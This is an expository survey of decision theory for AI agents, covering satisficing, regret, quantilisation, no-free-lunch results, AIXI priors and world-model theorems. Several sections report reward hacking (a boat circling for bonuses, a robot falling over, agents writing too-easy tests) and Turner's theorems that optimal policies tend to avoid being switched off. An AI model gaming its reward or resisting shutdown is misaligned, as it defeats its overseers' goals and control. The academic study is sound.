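In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, people had to get past obstacles on a simple grid to reach a goal. The researchers concluded that people plan with a simplified mental picture of the grid. This supports the idea that people save effort when they plan. It is weaker evidence that they balance effort against performance in the best way, because a fixed habit of ignoring some obstacles would also produce a simplified picture. A stricter test would make planning take more effort, for example by adding a second task, and check whether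 people simplify more, and by the amount the theory predicts.

Archer and colleagues propose an experiment in which participants would find their way through a virtual maze while memorising their route, and then estimate the distances between places. If the theory is right, the estimates should reflect decision information as well as the number of steps. Two places joined by a simple route should seem closer than two joined by an equally long but complicated one.

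### Can a cost be invented for any behaviour?

A theory that explains mistakes by the cost of avoiding them may be able to explain anything. Ortega and colleagues concede the general point that, for any policy, one can engineer an objective that makes it optimal. (A later section covers the corresponding result for rewards.) With information costs, this is possible even if the utilities and β are fixed. Given any policy π that takes every action with some positive probability, one can choose the default

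π₀(a) proportional to π(a) exp(−βU(a))

The exponential factors then cancel, and π is the optimal policy. For example, suppose a courier takes the worse of two routes 70% of the time, where the better route has utility 1, the worse has utility 0, and β is 2. His behaviour is optimal if his default is to take the worse route about 95% of the time.

Bounded optimality has the same weakness, since any program is bounded-optimal for a machine that can run no other program. We therefore learn very little from calling a person's choices optimal "given his cognitive limits" if our only evidence for those limits is the choices themselves.

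Ortega and colleagues accept that "optimal" is always relative to an objective, but they think stating the objective explains more than listing the agent's actions does, because it gives a reason the agent preferred this policy to the alternatives. But we can construct an objective to fit any behaviour, so an objective made to fit this policy can't show that the policy is sensible.

A better reply is to set the penalties for using resources before looking at the behaviour. In the mail-sorting example, anyone can measure the running times of the networks and the arrival times of the letters, and most programs turn out not to be optimal. Archer and colleagues remove one free choice by computing the default from the agent's own behaviour across all the squares it visits. They could still have used another default, such as the uniform one in earlier work they discuss, which penalises the agent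 for ruling out west and south even when the goal is always to the north or east.

One can also fit the costs to some choices and use them to predict others. Suppose utility is proportional to money, the default is uniform, and someone picks the better of two options 88% of the time when they differ by one dollar. This sets β at 2 per dollar. The model then predicts she will choose correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 50 cents and 98% of the time when it is two dollars. If she chooses correctly only 80% of the time when the difference is two dollars, the model can match her choices only if someone changes β or the default for that case alone.

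## Must a good policy be an optimal one?

A bounded-optimal program is still the best of a set, even if the set contains only programs that a slow machine can run. A designer can instead accept any policy that reaches a set level of performance or comes within a set margin of the best. This makes sense when finding the best policy takes too long, when no best policy exists, or when the designer doubts the reward used to rank policies.

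### Aspiration levels, margins and regret

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced *satisficing*. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets that level. Suppose the courier accepts any route of at most 12 steps, and one route in five on a large map is that short. If he examines routes in random order, he stops after five on average, however many the map contains. He doesn't have to rank the acceptable routes or know how good the best one is. But he still needs a measure (steps) and a level (12), and the route he takes depends on his search order.

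A policy is *ε-optimal* if it comes within a margin ε of the best. In Leike's definition, a policy π has this property if, after every history h,

V*(h) − V^π(h) < ε

where V* is the highest achievable value. This standard is useful when no optimal policy exists. In the earlier stopping problem, where stopping at step n earns 1 − 1/n, waiting until step 101 is 0.01-optimal. But checking the margin requires at least an upper limit on the best value, which a satisficer can do without.

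The words "after every history" matter because, as Leike points out, a policy that is ε-optimal at the start may not be ε-optimal later. A policy that attains the best value from the start does act optimally in every situation it can reach, since any mistake there would lower its average. But suppose a landslide blocks the long road on one trip in 100, and the courier then gives up, although a detour would certainly get him to the customer. He delivers 99% of parcels, so from the depot he is within 0.02 of the best. Once he reaches the landslide, his chance of delivering is 0 when it could be 1.

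Discounting can hide late mistakes in the same way. If γ is 0.99 and values lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after step 300 add at most 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 to the starting value. A policy that acts optimally for 300 steps and as badly as possible afterwards therefore has a starting value within 0.05 of the optimum.

*Regret* measures the shortfall over a whole run:

regret after m steps = highest expected total reward in m steps − the policy's expected total reward

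This measure does not discount later rewards. If the courier earns 1 per parcel and has 100 parcels to deliver, he expects to deliver 95 by the short track and all 100 by the road, so taking the track gives him a regret of 5. Researchers mostly apply regret to agents that have to learn their environment. They consider a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than m, so that the average shortfall per step shrinks to zero.

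In some problems, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than linearly with the number of steps. In an example Leike takes from Marcus Hutter, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever it picks, its regret after m steps is m in one of the two possible environments. Choosing by coin toss makes the expected regret m/2 in both. Leike proves that regret can grow more slowly than linearly if the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes and the agent's discounting of future rewards meets certain conditions.

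Without recovery, even the optimal discounted policy can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps, m. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or 0.4 at every step forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, these options are worth 1 and 0.8. The optimal policy takes the first, and its regret over m steps is 0.4m − 1.

Leike also considers asymptotic optimality, which concerns only the long run. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero. Such a policy can still be poor by any ordinary measure. An agent in an inescapable trap meets the standard, because all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. Worse, to meet the standard in every environment of the class, an agent has to explore the traps, in case one contains a hidden reward.

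### A threshold does not limit effort

Whether satisficing limits an agent's use of resources depends on where the threshold applies. Suppose a customer needs at least one copy of a document, and each van on the short track gets through with probability 0.95, independently of the others. One van succeeds with probability 0.95, two with 0.9975 and three with 0.999875. An agent that maximises the *probability* of meeting the threshold will send every van it can find. It is an ordinary reward maximiser whose reward is 1 if a copy arrives and 0 otherwise.

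An upper limit doesn't change this, because an agent that has to deliver exactly one copy can keep raising its probability of success by rechecking the count.

The employer can instead apply the threshold to the policy's value and accept any plan that succeeds with probability at least 0.9. One van is then enough, but 50 vans are also acceptable, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses among the acceptable plans. It could choose the plan that uses the fewest resources, but this is again a form of optimisation.

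*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for meeting a user's targets without maximising. The agent tracks several quantities, such as the number of apples, the number of oranges and the money spent. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, for example ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. For each state, the method calculates which expected totals some policy could still achieve. It then gives each possible next state a target within that state's range, so that the overall expected total stays acceptable. If an action is equally likely to lead to a shop with eight pieces of fruit left or one with 20, the agent can aim for six in the first and 14 in the second, an average of ten.

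Usually, many policies meet the user's requirement, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour cautious actions. Their guarantee covers processes that have a known model and never return to an earlier state. Like the earlier limit on average fuel use, the guarantee doesn't control single trips, so a user who wants about ten pieces of fruit on every trip has to express that through an additional quantity.

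### The best policy for the wrong reward

Stopping short of the optimum can be an advantage when the stated reward differs from the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program that played a boat-racing game. Its policy got a good score by steering the boat in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course, so it was useless for racing.

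Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, is safe to optimise. They call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two rewards. Improving the policy by one reward can then make it worse by the other.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more under the true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, the pair is unhackable. Any list that scores higher on the proxy includes at least one more of the two rewarded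 rooms, so its true reward is no lower even if it omits the kitchen.

This protection disappears once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward defines a direction in which these frequencies should change. If the directions of two rewards differ, some third direction raises one value and lowers the other, and a policy that gives every action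 some probability can always move slightly in that direction. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. On any finite set of policies, however, at least one pair of rewards is unhackable even though the two rank the policies differently and neither gives them all the same value.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will produce it. Any policy that maximises the reward for the attic and the bedroom cleans both, so it earns at least 2 of the 3 available points. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

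*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the condition for an unhackable proxy too restrictive. Their alternative requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Suppose an employer wants parcels delivered but rewards speed, and the fastest policy delivers 95% of them. The reward is hackable if the usual drivers deliver 97%, but not if they deliver 90%, even though a slower policy would deliver every parcel. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this weaker definition to prove that its method of correcting a reward prevents hacking under the conditions of its main theorem.

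### When more optimisation makes things worse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A small example shows how a little optimisation can help and a lot can hurt. Suppose an agent has 12 plans. Ten achieve nothing and score 0 on the proxy. One completes the task and scores 0.9. One exploits a flaw in the proxy and scores 1 without completing the task. The agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(β × score), as in the previous section.

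With β at 0, the agent does the job 8% of the time. With β at 4.5, it does the job 36% of the time, because it avoids the ten useless plans. With β at 50, it does the job less than 1% of the time, because it also reliably prefers the flaw to the job.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random processes. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended them to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then increased optimisation pressure in two ways, by applying the exponential rule above to the long-run value of each action and by shrinking a bonus for randomness. They recorded a drop whenever the policy at full pressure earned less true reward than an earlier one. Drops occurred in 19.3% of the experiments,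 which produced 30,400 data points.

The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, and designers don't choose proxies at random. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Nine is a small sample, and Pan and colleagues were looking for failures, so neither figure measures how often a carefully designed reward fails.

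Karwowski and colleagues also explain the drop. At first, almost any change that improves the proxy also improves the true reward, if the directions in which the two rewards increase are less than a right angle apart. As the policy reaches the limits of what the environment allows, fewer directions remain open, and the one that still improves the proxy may lower the true reward. From this they derive a rule for stopping training early, which provably avoids the drop if one knows how far apart the two rewards can be. The rule may also stop training when further optimisation would have helped.

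### Choosing at random from the better actions

Quantilisation limits optimisation in another way. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a stated utility U, a base distribution D of actions that people trust, and a share q. It ranks the actions by U and picks at random, in proportion to D, from the top share q. If D consists of 1,000 recorded trips by experienced drivers and q is 0.1, the quantiliser imitates one of the 100 highest-scoring trips. With q = 1 it imitates the drivers, and as q approaches 0 its choice approaches the highest-scoring action in D.

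Restricting the choice to a share q of the distribution raises the probability of any remaining action by a factor of at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose drivers cause a disaster with a harm of 1,000,000 once in 10,000 trips, which is an average harm of 100 per trip. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 1,000 trips, so its average harm is at most 1,000 per trip. If the disastrous action has the highest score, a maximiser takes it every time.

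The agents with information costs in the previous section also started from a default policy, but they had no such cap. Suppose the default gives a plan a probability of one in a million, its stated utility is 20, and all other plans have utility 0. With β = 1, the exponential rule chooses this plan 99.8% of the time, because it weights the plan's default probability by e²⁰, which is about 485 million. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses it with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

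Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the true result as the stated utility plus an unstated part. If the unstated part is never positive and averages no worse than −k for the demonstrators, the quantiliser is certain to achieve an expected result of at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

A smaller q raises the first term but also the possible loss. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under D, the first term is 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8, while imitation guarantees 0.48.

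The guarantee weakens if demonstrators do unstated good as well as harm. Suppose half their trips have an unstated benefit of 100 and half an unstated harm of 100. The average is zero, but all the fastest trips may be harmful ones. Carey works out which approach has the best guarantee in each case:

| Unstated part of the result | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower one | Quantilisation |
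| Has a lower limit but no upper one | Maximisation or imitation |
| Has neither | Imitation |

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser learned to fall over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, and only at q = 0.01. On the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so the results support avoiding maximisation more than they support quantilisation.

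*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas hard optimisation may select only bad options. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Records of human behaviour, an obvious source, contain few examples of tasks that people do badly or have never attempted.

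Repeated decisions are another difficulty. An agent that quantilises ten decisions separately with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, the agent has to quantilise over complete plans to keep the factor at 2.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at all kinds of planning. The report is more favourable to limiting the time horizon used in training. In test-driven development, a programmer first writes tests and then the code that must pass them, so an agent rewarded for passing can learn to write tests that are too easy. In Farquhar and colleagues' (2025) method, an overseer's approval determines the reward for each step, and later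 outcomes don't affect it. The report says this prevented such multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents.

### Do optimal policies keep their options open?

Some behaviour may be optimal for most rewards, including mistaken ones. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids being switched off.

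The argument relies on counting. Suppose the courier can either stay at the depot for good or drive to a crossroads, from which he can reach any of three villages and stay there. His discount factor γ is close to 1, so only the place where he ends up matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the depot and the three villages in 24 ways. A village has the highest reward in 18 of them, so the optimal policy is to drive to the crossroads in three-quarters of the assignments. With 99 villages, the share would be 99%.

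The general result concerns finite Markov decision processes and an agent that acts optimally in them. It requires a symmetry in which the futures remaining after one action include a copy, with the states relabelled, of those remaining after the other. "Most" refers to the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. The version about where the agent ends up requires γ to be close to 1.

The share isn't the probability that a real system will resist being switched off, because designers don't pick rewards by shuffling them. An employer who wants the van at the depot can put the highest reward there. The share also depends on how one describes the environment. If the depot has six parking bays and each counts as a separate state, the highest reward is in a village in only a third of the assignments.

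Another objection is that trained agents need not be optimal. Skalse and colleagues warn against assuming that training will find an optimal policy, since reinforcement learning often settles on a worse one. Turner himself describes a scenario in which agents are rewarded for completing tasks but learn to pursue other objectives that correlated with reward during training. A theorem about policies that maximise the stated reward doesn't directly apply to such agents.

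Turner replies that the counting argument doesn't need optimality, only a decision procedure that is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its target changes its choices to match. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers the same point. Suppose the courier is a satisficer who accepts the two places with the highest rewards and picks one at random. Averaged over the 24 assignments, he still ends up in a village three-quarters of the time. The same holds for a quantiliser whose base distribution treats all four places alike.

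Turner argues that useful training methods are often retargetable. This is plausible because developers want to apply one method to many tasks, but experiments are needed to show how much a particular trained system's behaviour follows its target. A procedure can also be designed to be less retargetable. If trusted drivers park at the depot 97% of the time and go to each village 1% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 ends up in a village at most 6% of the time, whichever place has the highest reward.

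## Can a policy be optimal without being given a particular goal?

Turner's argument about keeping options open was based on many possible rewards rather than a single one. We could try to find a best policy without choosing a goal by averaging over all possible rewards, but in the simplest version, all policies tie.

### Why the average is the same for every policy

Take any finite controlled process and draw a reward R(s,a) for each state and action, independently and always with the same mean m. Now take a policy that ignores the draw. The probability that it takes action a in state s at step t doesn't depend on the rewards, so its expected return is

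Σₜ γᵗ Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) × E[R(s,a)] = Σₜ γᵗ m = m/(1 − γ)

The inner sum runs over all states and actions, and its probabilities add up to 1. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, every such policy has a value of 5, whether the courier delivers parcels, sits at the depot or drives into the river.

A policy that reacts to the rewards can do better. Suppose two roads lead from the depot and back again in one step, each with its own fixed reward drawn from the same distribution. A courier who tries each road once and then keeps to the better one expects 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 6.67 ≈ 6.35, because the better of two such rewards averages 2/3. If the reward were drawn afresh on every trip, his experience would not help and he would again expect 5.

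We could also judge a policy by its worst case across the possible rewards instead of its average. In Turner's example with two states, one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the same policy is judged under both possible assignments. An agent that stays in one state gets either all of the attainable reward or none of it. An agent that alternates gets half in either case, and no policy can guarantee more. The worst case therefore ranks alternating above staying, but even the best guarantee is poor. Turner also proves that no policy does well in the worst case if the set of possible rewards is large enough.

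### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the tie to algorithms that learn as they go. In the version for search, an algorithm looks for a good point in a finite set by examining one new point at a time. Wolpert and Macready proved that all such algorithms perform equally well on average over all functions that assign values to the points. An algorithm that moves towards better values therefore finds the best value no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards worse values.

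Banning repeated points removes the advantage the courier gained by returning to the better road. Earlier points give no information about a new one.

Equal weights for all functions are sufficient for this result but not necessary. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition, which is that two functions must be equally likely whenever one is a rearrangement of the other, with the same values at different points.

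For example, suppose three routes lie side by side and exactly two of them are short. If all three arrangements are equally likely, a courier finds a short route after 4/3 looks on average, whichever he checks first. If the short routes are always neighbours, the arrangement "short, long, short" is impossible, so the middle route is always short. Checking it first takes one look, while starting at either end takes 1.5 on average.

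Igel and Toussaint also point out that very few sets of functions contain all the rearrangements of their members. With three routes that can each be short or long, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions have this property. They conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

This doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that showing real problems aren't uniformly distributed is not enough to justify a particular search method, because the method has to suit the actual distribution. He treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not advocate it. He sees the main lesson as being that an algorithm that does better than random search on some functions must do worse on the others by the same total amount.

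One of Wolpert's examples compares two ways of choosing between prediction methods. Cross-validation tests each method on data it wasn't trained on and picks the one with the lowest error, while "anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the highest. Both work equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and concludes that scientists share an assumption about which problems the world presents, although it is very hard to write down.

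The uniform distribution is itself a strong assumption. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes a case with eight possible learning situations. If each has probability 1/8, every learning algorithm has an expected error of ½, the same as guessing. Under such a distribution, a courier who has found a hundred short routes in a row has no more reason than before to expect the next one to be short. Someone who adopts a uniform distribution because they know nothing is in effect assuming that past experience doesn't help predict new cases.

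### Giving simple worlds more weight

One way to break the tie is to give simple worlds more weight. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, weight each function f by 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A function whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. They argue that this is a natural choice if some unknown computer program generated the function, since feeding a computer random bits produces functions with roughly these probabilities.

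When maps with shorter programs get more weight, some search algorithms provably do better on average than others, but no computable algorithm can do much better than random search. Consider maps with a single short route among a million. A program for such a map only needs to specify which route is short, which takes about 20 bits plus a fixed amount. The million possible maps therefore hold a substantial share of the total weight, and every search needs about 500,000 looks on average to find the short route in them. Wolpert objected to earlier work of this type because it assumes one particular prior, under which it is unsurprising that algorithms differ.

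Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter applied the same weighting to agents. They understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π,ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, each with its own rewards between 0 and 1. V(π,ν) is the policy's discounted value in ν, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weight w(ν) can be 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, is the agent that maximises this sum, though no computer can run it exactly. It starts with the weights as its beliefs, updates them on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

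AIXI doesn't need a particular goal in advance, but it needs rewards. Suppose each environment has the same weight as a twin in which every reward r becomes 1 − r, and no run ends early. A policy that ignores its rewards then scores V in one and 1 − V in the other, so it scores ½ overall, as in the derivation at the start of this section. AIXI can score higher only because it can use the rewards to infer which twin it is in. The designer of the environment still sets the goal, and AIXI learns it by acting.

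### How the prior can decide everything

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, ask how much of AIXI's optimality remains under different weights. The weights depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, which depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program). This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took, so a false belief about the other actions can last forever.

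They prove this with a "dogmatic" prior. Pick any computable policy π, for example one that never leaves the depot, and any ordinary mixture of environments ξ. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The new prior mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + ½εξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. It keeps believing in ν with probability 1/(1 + ε) and in ξ with probability ε/(1 + ε). If it departs from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, which makes at most ε/(1 + ε) in all. If following π is worth more than ε, it will therefore go on following π.

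With ε at 0.01, a departure seems to be worth at most 0.0099. An agent whose habit earns 0.02 per step will keep to it, even if another action would earn 1 every step. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with this prior does worse than someone tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward is unaffected, because the threat concerns later rewards.

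Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can therefore score arbitrarily close to the highest possible intelligence score under some choice of weights. Even AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest if its own weights differ from the test's.

Leike and Hutter construct another prior for agents with a finite lifetime. It combines each action with a fresh secret coin toss before the action reaches the environment. The environment then receives random actions whatever the agent does, so all policies are optimal.

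Every policy satisfies Pareto optimality, the prior-free definition from the section on reward. Leike and Hutter prove this by showing that any rival that beats a policy π in one environment loses to it in another. In the first environment, there is a shortest history after which the two act differently and the rival goes on to do better. A second environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it doesn't, so the rival does worse there. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because it needs only one finite history and one action. For example, a courier who always drives into the river is Pareto optimal because driving into the river earns the most reward in some computable environment.

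### Can the prior be repaired?

Excluding bad priors as unnatural would require a definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples look unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition. One proposal requires that the machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with little extra code. The reference machine must still be chosen, and the restriction can be weak. For the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01, the prior's machine can run the reference machine's programs with only seven extra bits, though running its programs on the reference machine also requires a description of π.

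Making the agent explore is more promising. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws an environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for that environment for a while. Leike later proved that this method eventually does as well as the best policy. Under the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01, about one draw in 100 selects the ordinary mixture instead of the threatening environment. The agent then has a chance to depart from π and discover that the threat is false.

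If the threat is real, the same departure permanently ruins the agent. Leike's guarantee on regret from the previous section therefore holds only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. An earlier method, BayesExp, also adds exploration to a Bayesian agent, but Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it believes to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The ordinary Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally without modification if every environment in the class is a Markov decision process in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, and if its planning horizon grows without limit.

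### Competence at many goals

Telling the agent which goal to pursue removes the conflict between goals. A goal-conditioned policy can turn left for one goal and right for its opposite, so we can require it to do well at every goal in a family without deciding how much each one matters. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent this way.

Their goals are instructions such as "eventually reach the office" or "be in the corridor at the next step". A sequence of n such instructions has depth n, and a goal can offer several sequences as alternatives. A policy counts as competent if, for every goal of depth at most n,

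P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest achievable P(success)

If the best possible agent succeeds half the time and δ is 0.2, a competent agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. This definition needs no reward or prior, but someone still has to choose the family of goals, the depth and the permitted shortfall.

Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy determines an approximate model of its environment, meaning that one can estimate the probability of each transition by giving the agent suitable goals and watching what it does. They assume that the environment is finite, that its probabilities don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out a river that traps the van for good. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, sees the true state and never randomises.

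Each goal in the proof makes the agent choose between two outcomes. Suppose again that a failed crossing washes the courier's van back to the depot. We give him this goal: "Either honk first, and then make at most k successful crossings in 20 attempts, or flash your lights first, and then make more than k." His first action shows which outcome he has chosen. If crossings succeed with probability 0.95, the chance of at most 18 successes is 26%, and the chance of at most 19 is 64%. A perfect agent therefore flashes his lights when k is 18 and honks when k is 19. An observer who sees him switch from flashing to honking between these values can infer that the probability of a successful crossing is about 19/20, without seeing him cross.

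For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = ½, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. An agent that falls 90% short of the best achievable success rate has the same bound at a depth of 901. Even a poor agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it retains some competence at very long tasks. For a rare event with a probability of one in a thousand, however, the bound at a depth of 101 is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without knowing about such a hazard.

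No similar result holds for agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve in the next step. Richens and colleagues construct such a policy that stays optimal whatever the transition probability is, so that probability can't be inferred from the policy's actions.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tried, their agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at about the predicted rate. This suggests that the assumption is stronger than necessary, though a result from 20 states is weak evidence about large systems.

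Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning how the environment works. The theorem supports this in the sense that the policy must contain this information, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The bets are close to direct questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent must encode the odds to answer them well. A model of the environment is equally useful for a goal and its opposite, so competence at many goals is evidence of what an agent knows but gives no reason to prefer one of those goals.

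### Chance, hidden states and partial competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions. It allows the agent to randomise, provided that δ is below ½. An agent allowed to fall short by half could decide every bet by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing about the transition. Below that limit, the agent must favour the more likely outcome when the odds are uneven enough, so an observer who knows how likely the agent is to choose each bet can still estimate the transition, though with a larger error.

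Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. Each bet offers only two sequences, such as "one failed crossing" and "s successful crossings in a row". If 5% of crossings fail, a perfect agent bets on the successes when s is 58 and on the failure when s is 59. From this switch alone, we can infer that the probability of failure is between about 4.96% and 5.03%.

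More surprisingly, the result still holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if all states look the same. This is because the goals still refer to true states and have no time limit. Only the initial bet requires knowledge. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may reach the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead, and might also fail if delay is penalized.

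Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to be competent only on average over a set of bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse side a tenth of the time wins with probability 0.74, which is 7.5% below the best possible. Conversely, a small average shortfall limits how often the agent bets wrongly when the odds are clear. Nayebi weights all the test bets equally, however, so an agent can score well while failing badly at a few that someone might care about.

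For hidden states, Nayebi uses bets about future observations as goals. If an agent has low regret on these bets, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions, but its low regret doesn't reveal the true transition probabilities. This doesn't contradict Cifuentes, because the two use different goals. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

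*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines agents that are competent at only some goals. It proves that one can construct a false model of the environment under which such an agent's policy still looks competent, so watching the policy is not enough to recover the whole environment. The paper's method certifies only particular transitions, such as bottlenecks that the agent has to handle almost optimally.

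### Control as an objective

Some researchers replace external reward with a quantity calculated from the agent's own situation. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced, measures how much influence an agent's actions have over its future:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. A courier driving a van at a crossroads, with four roads leading to four different places, has an empowerment of 2 bits for a single move. In a cul-de-sac, where he can only stay or drive out, he has 1 bit. If a storm carries the van to a random place regardless of what he does, his empowerment is zero.

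This avoids naming a goal, but it still supplies a standard for judging policies. Once someone has chosen the number of moves, every state has a value that a designer can use as a reward. Under that reward, the courier whose customer lives in the cul-de-sac scores higher by waiting at the crossroads with the parcel than by delivering it. The value also depends on how the environment is described, because dividing one place into several states can increase the information.

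The usual answer is that control is useful for whatever goal comes later. Modirshanechi and colleagues make this precise for a related method, in which an agent learns skills without reward and then uses them to reach goals. In training, the agent maximises the mutual information I(Z; S′), where Z is a skill picked at random and S′ is here some feature of the resulting behaviour. The agent scores well if an observer can tell from its behaviour which skill it is using.

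The choice of S′ affects which skills are best. Suppose a courier has four skills. Two lead to the same village by different roads, and the others lead to two other villages. If S′ is his final position, the score is 1.5 bits. If S′ is his whole journey, it is 2 bits, the maximum for four skills. Replacing one of the duplicate skills with one that leads to a fourth village would raise the first score but not the second.

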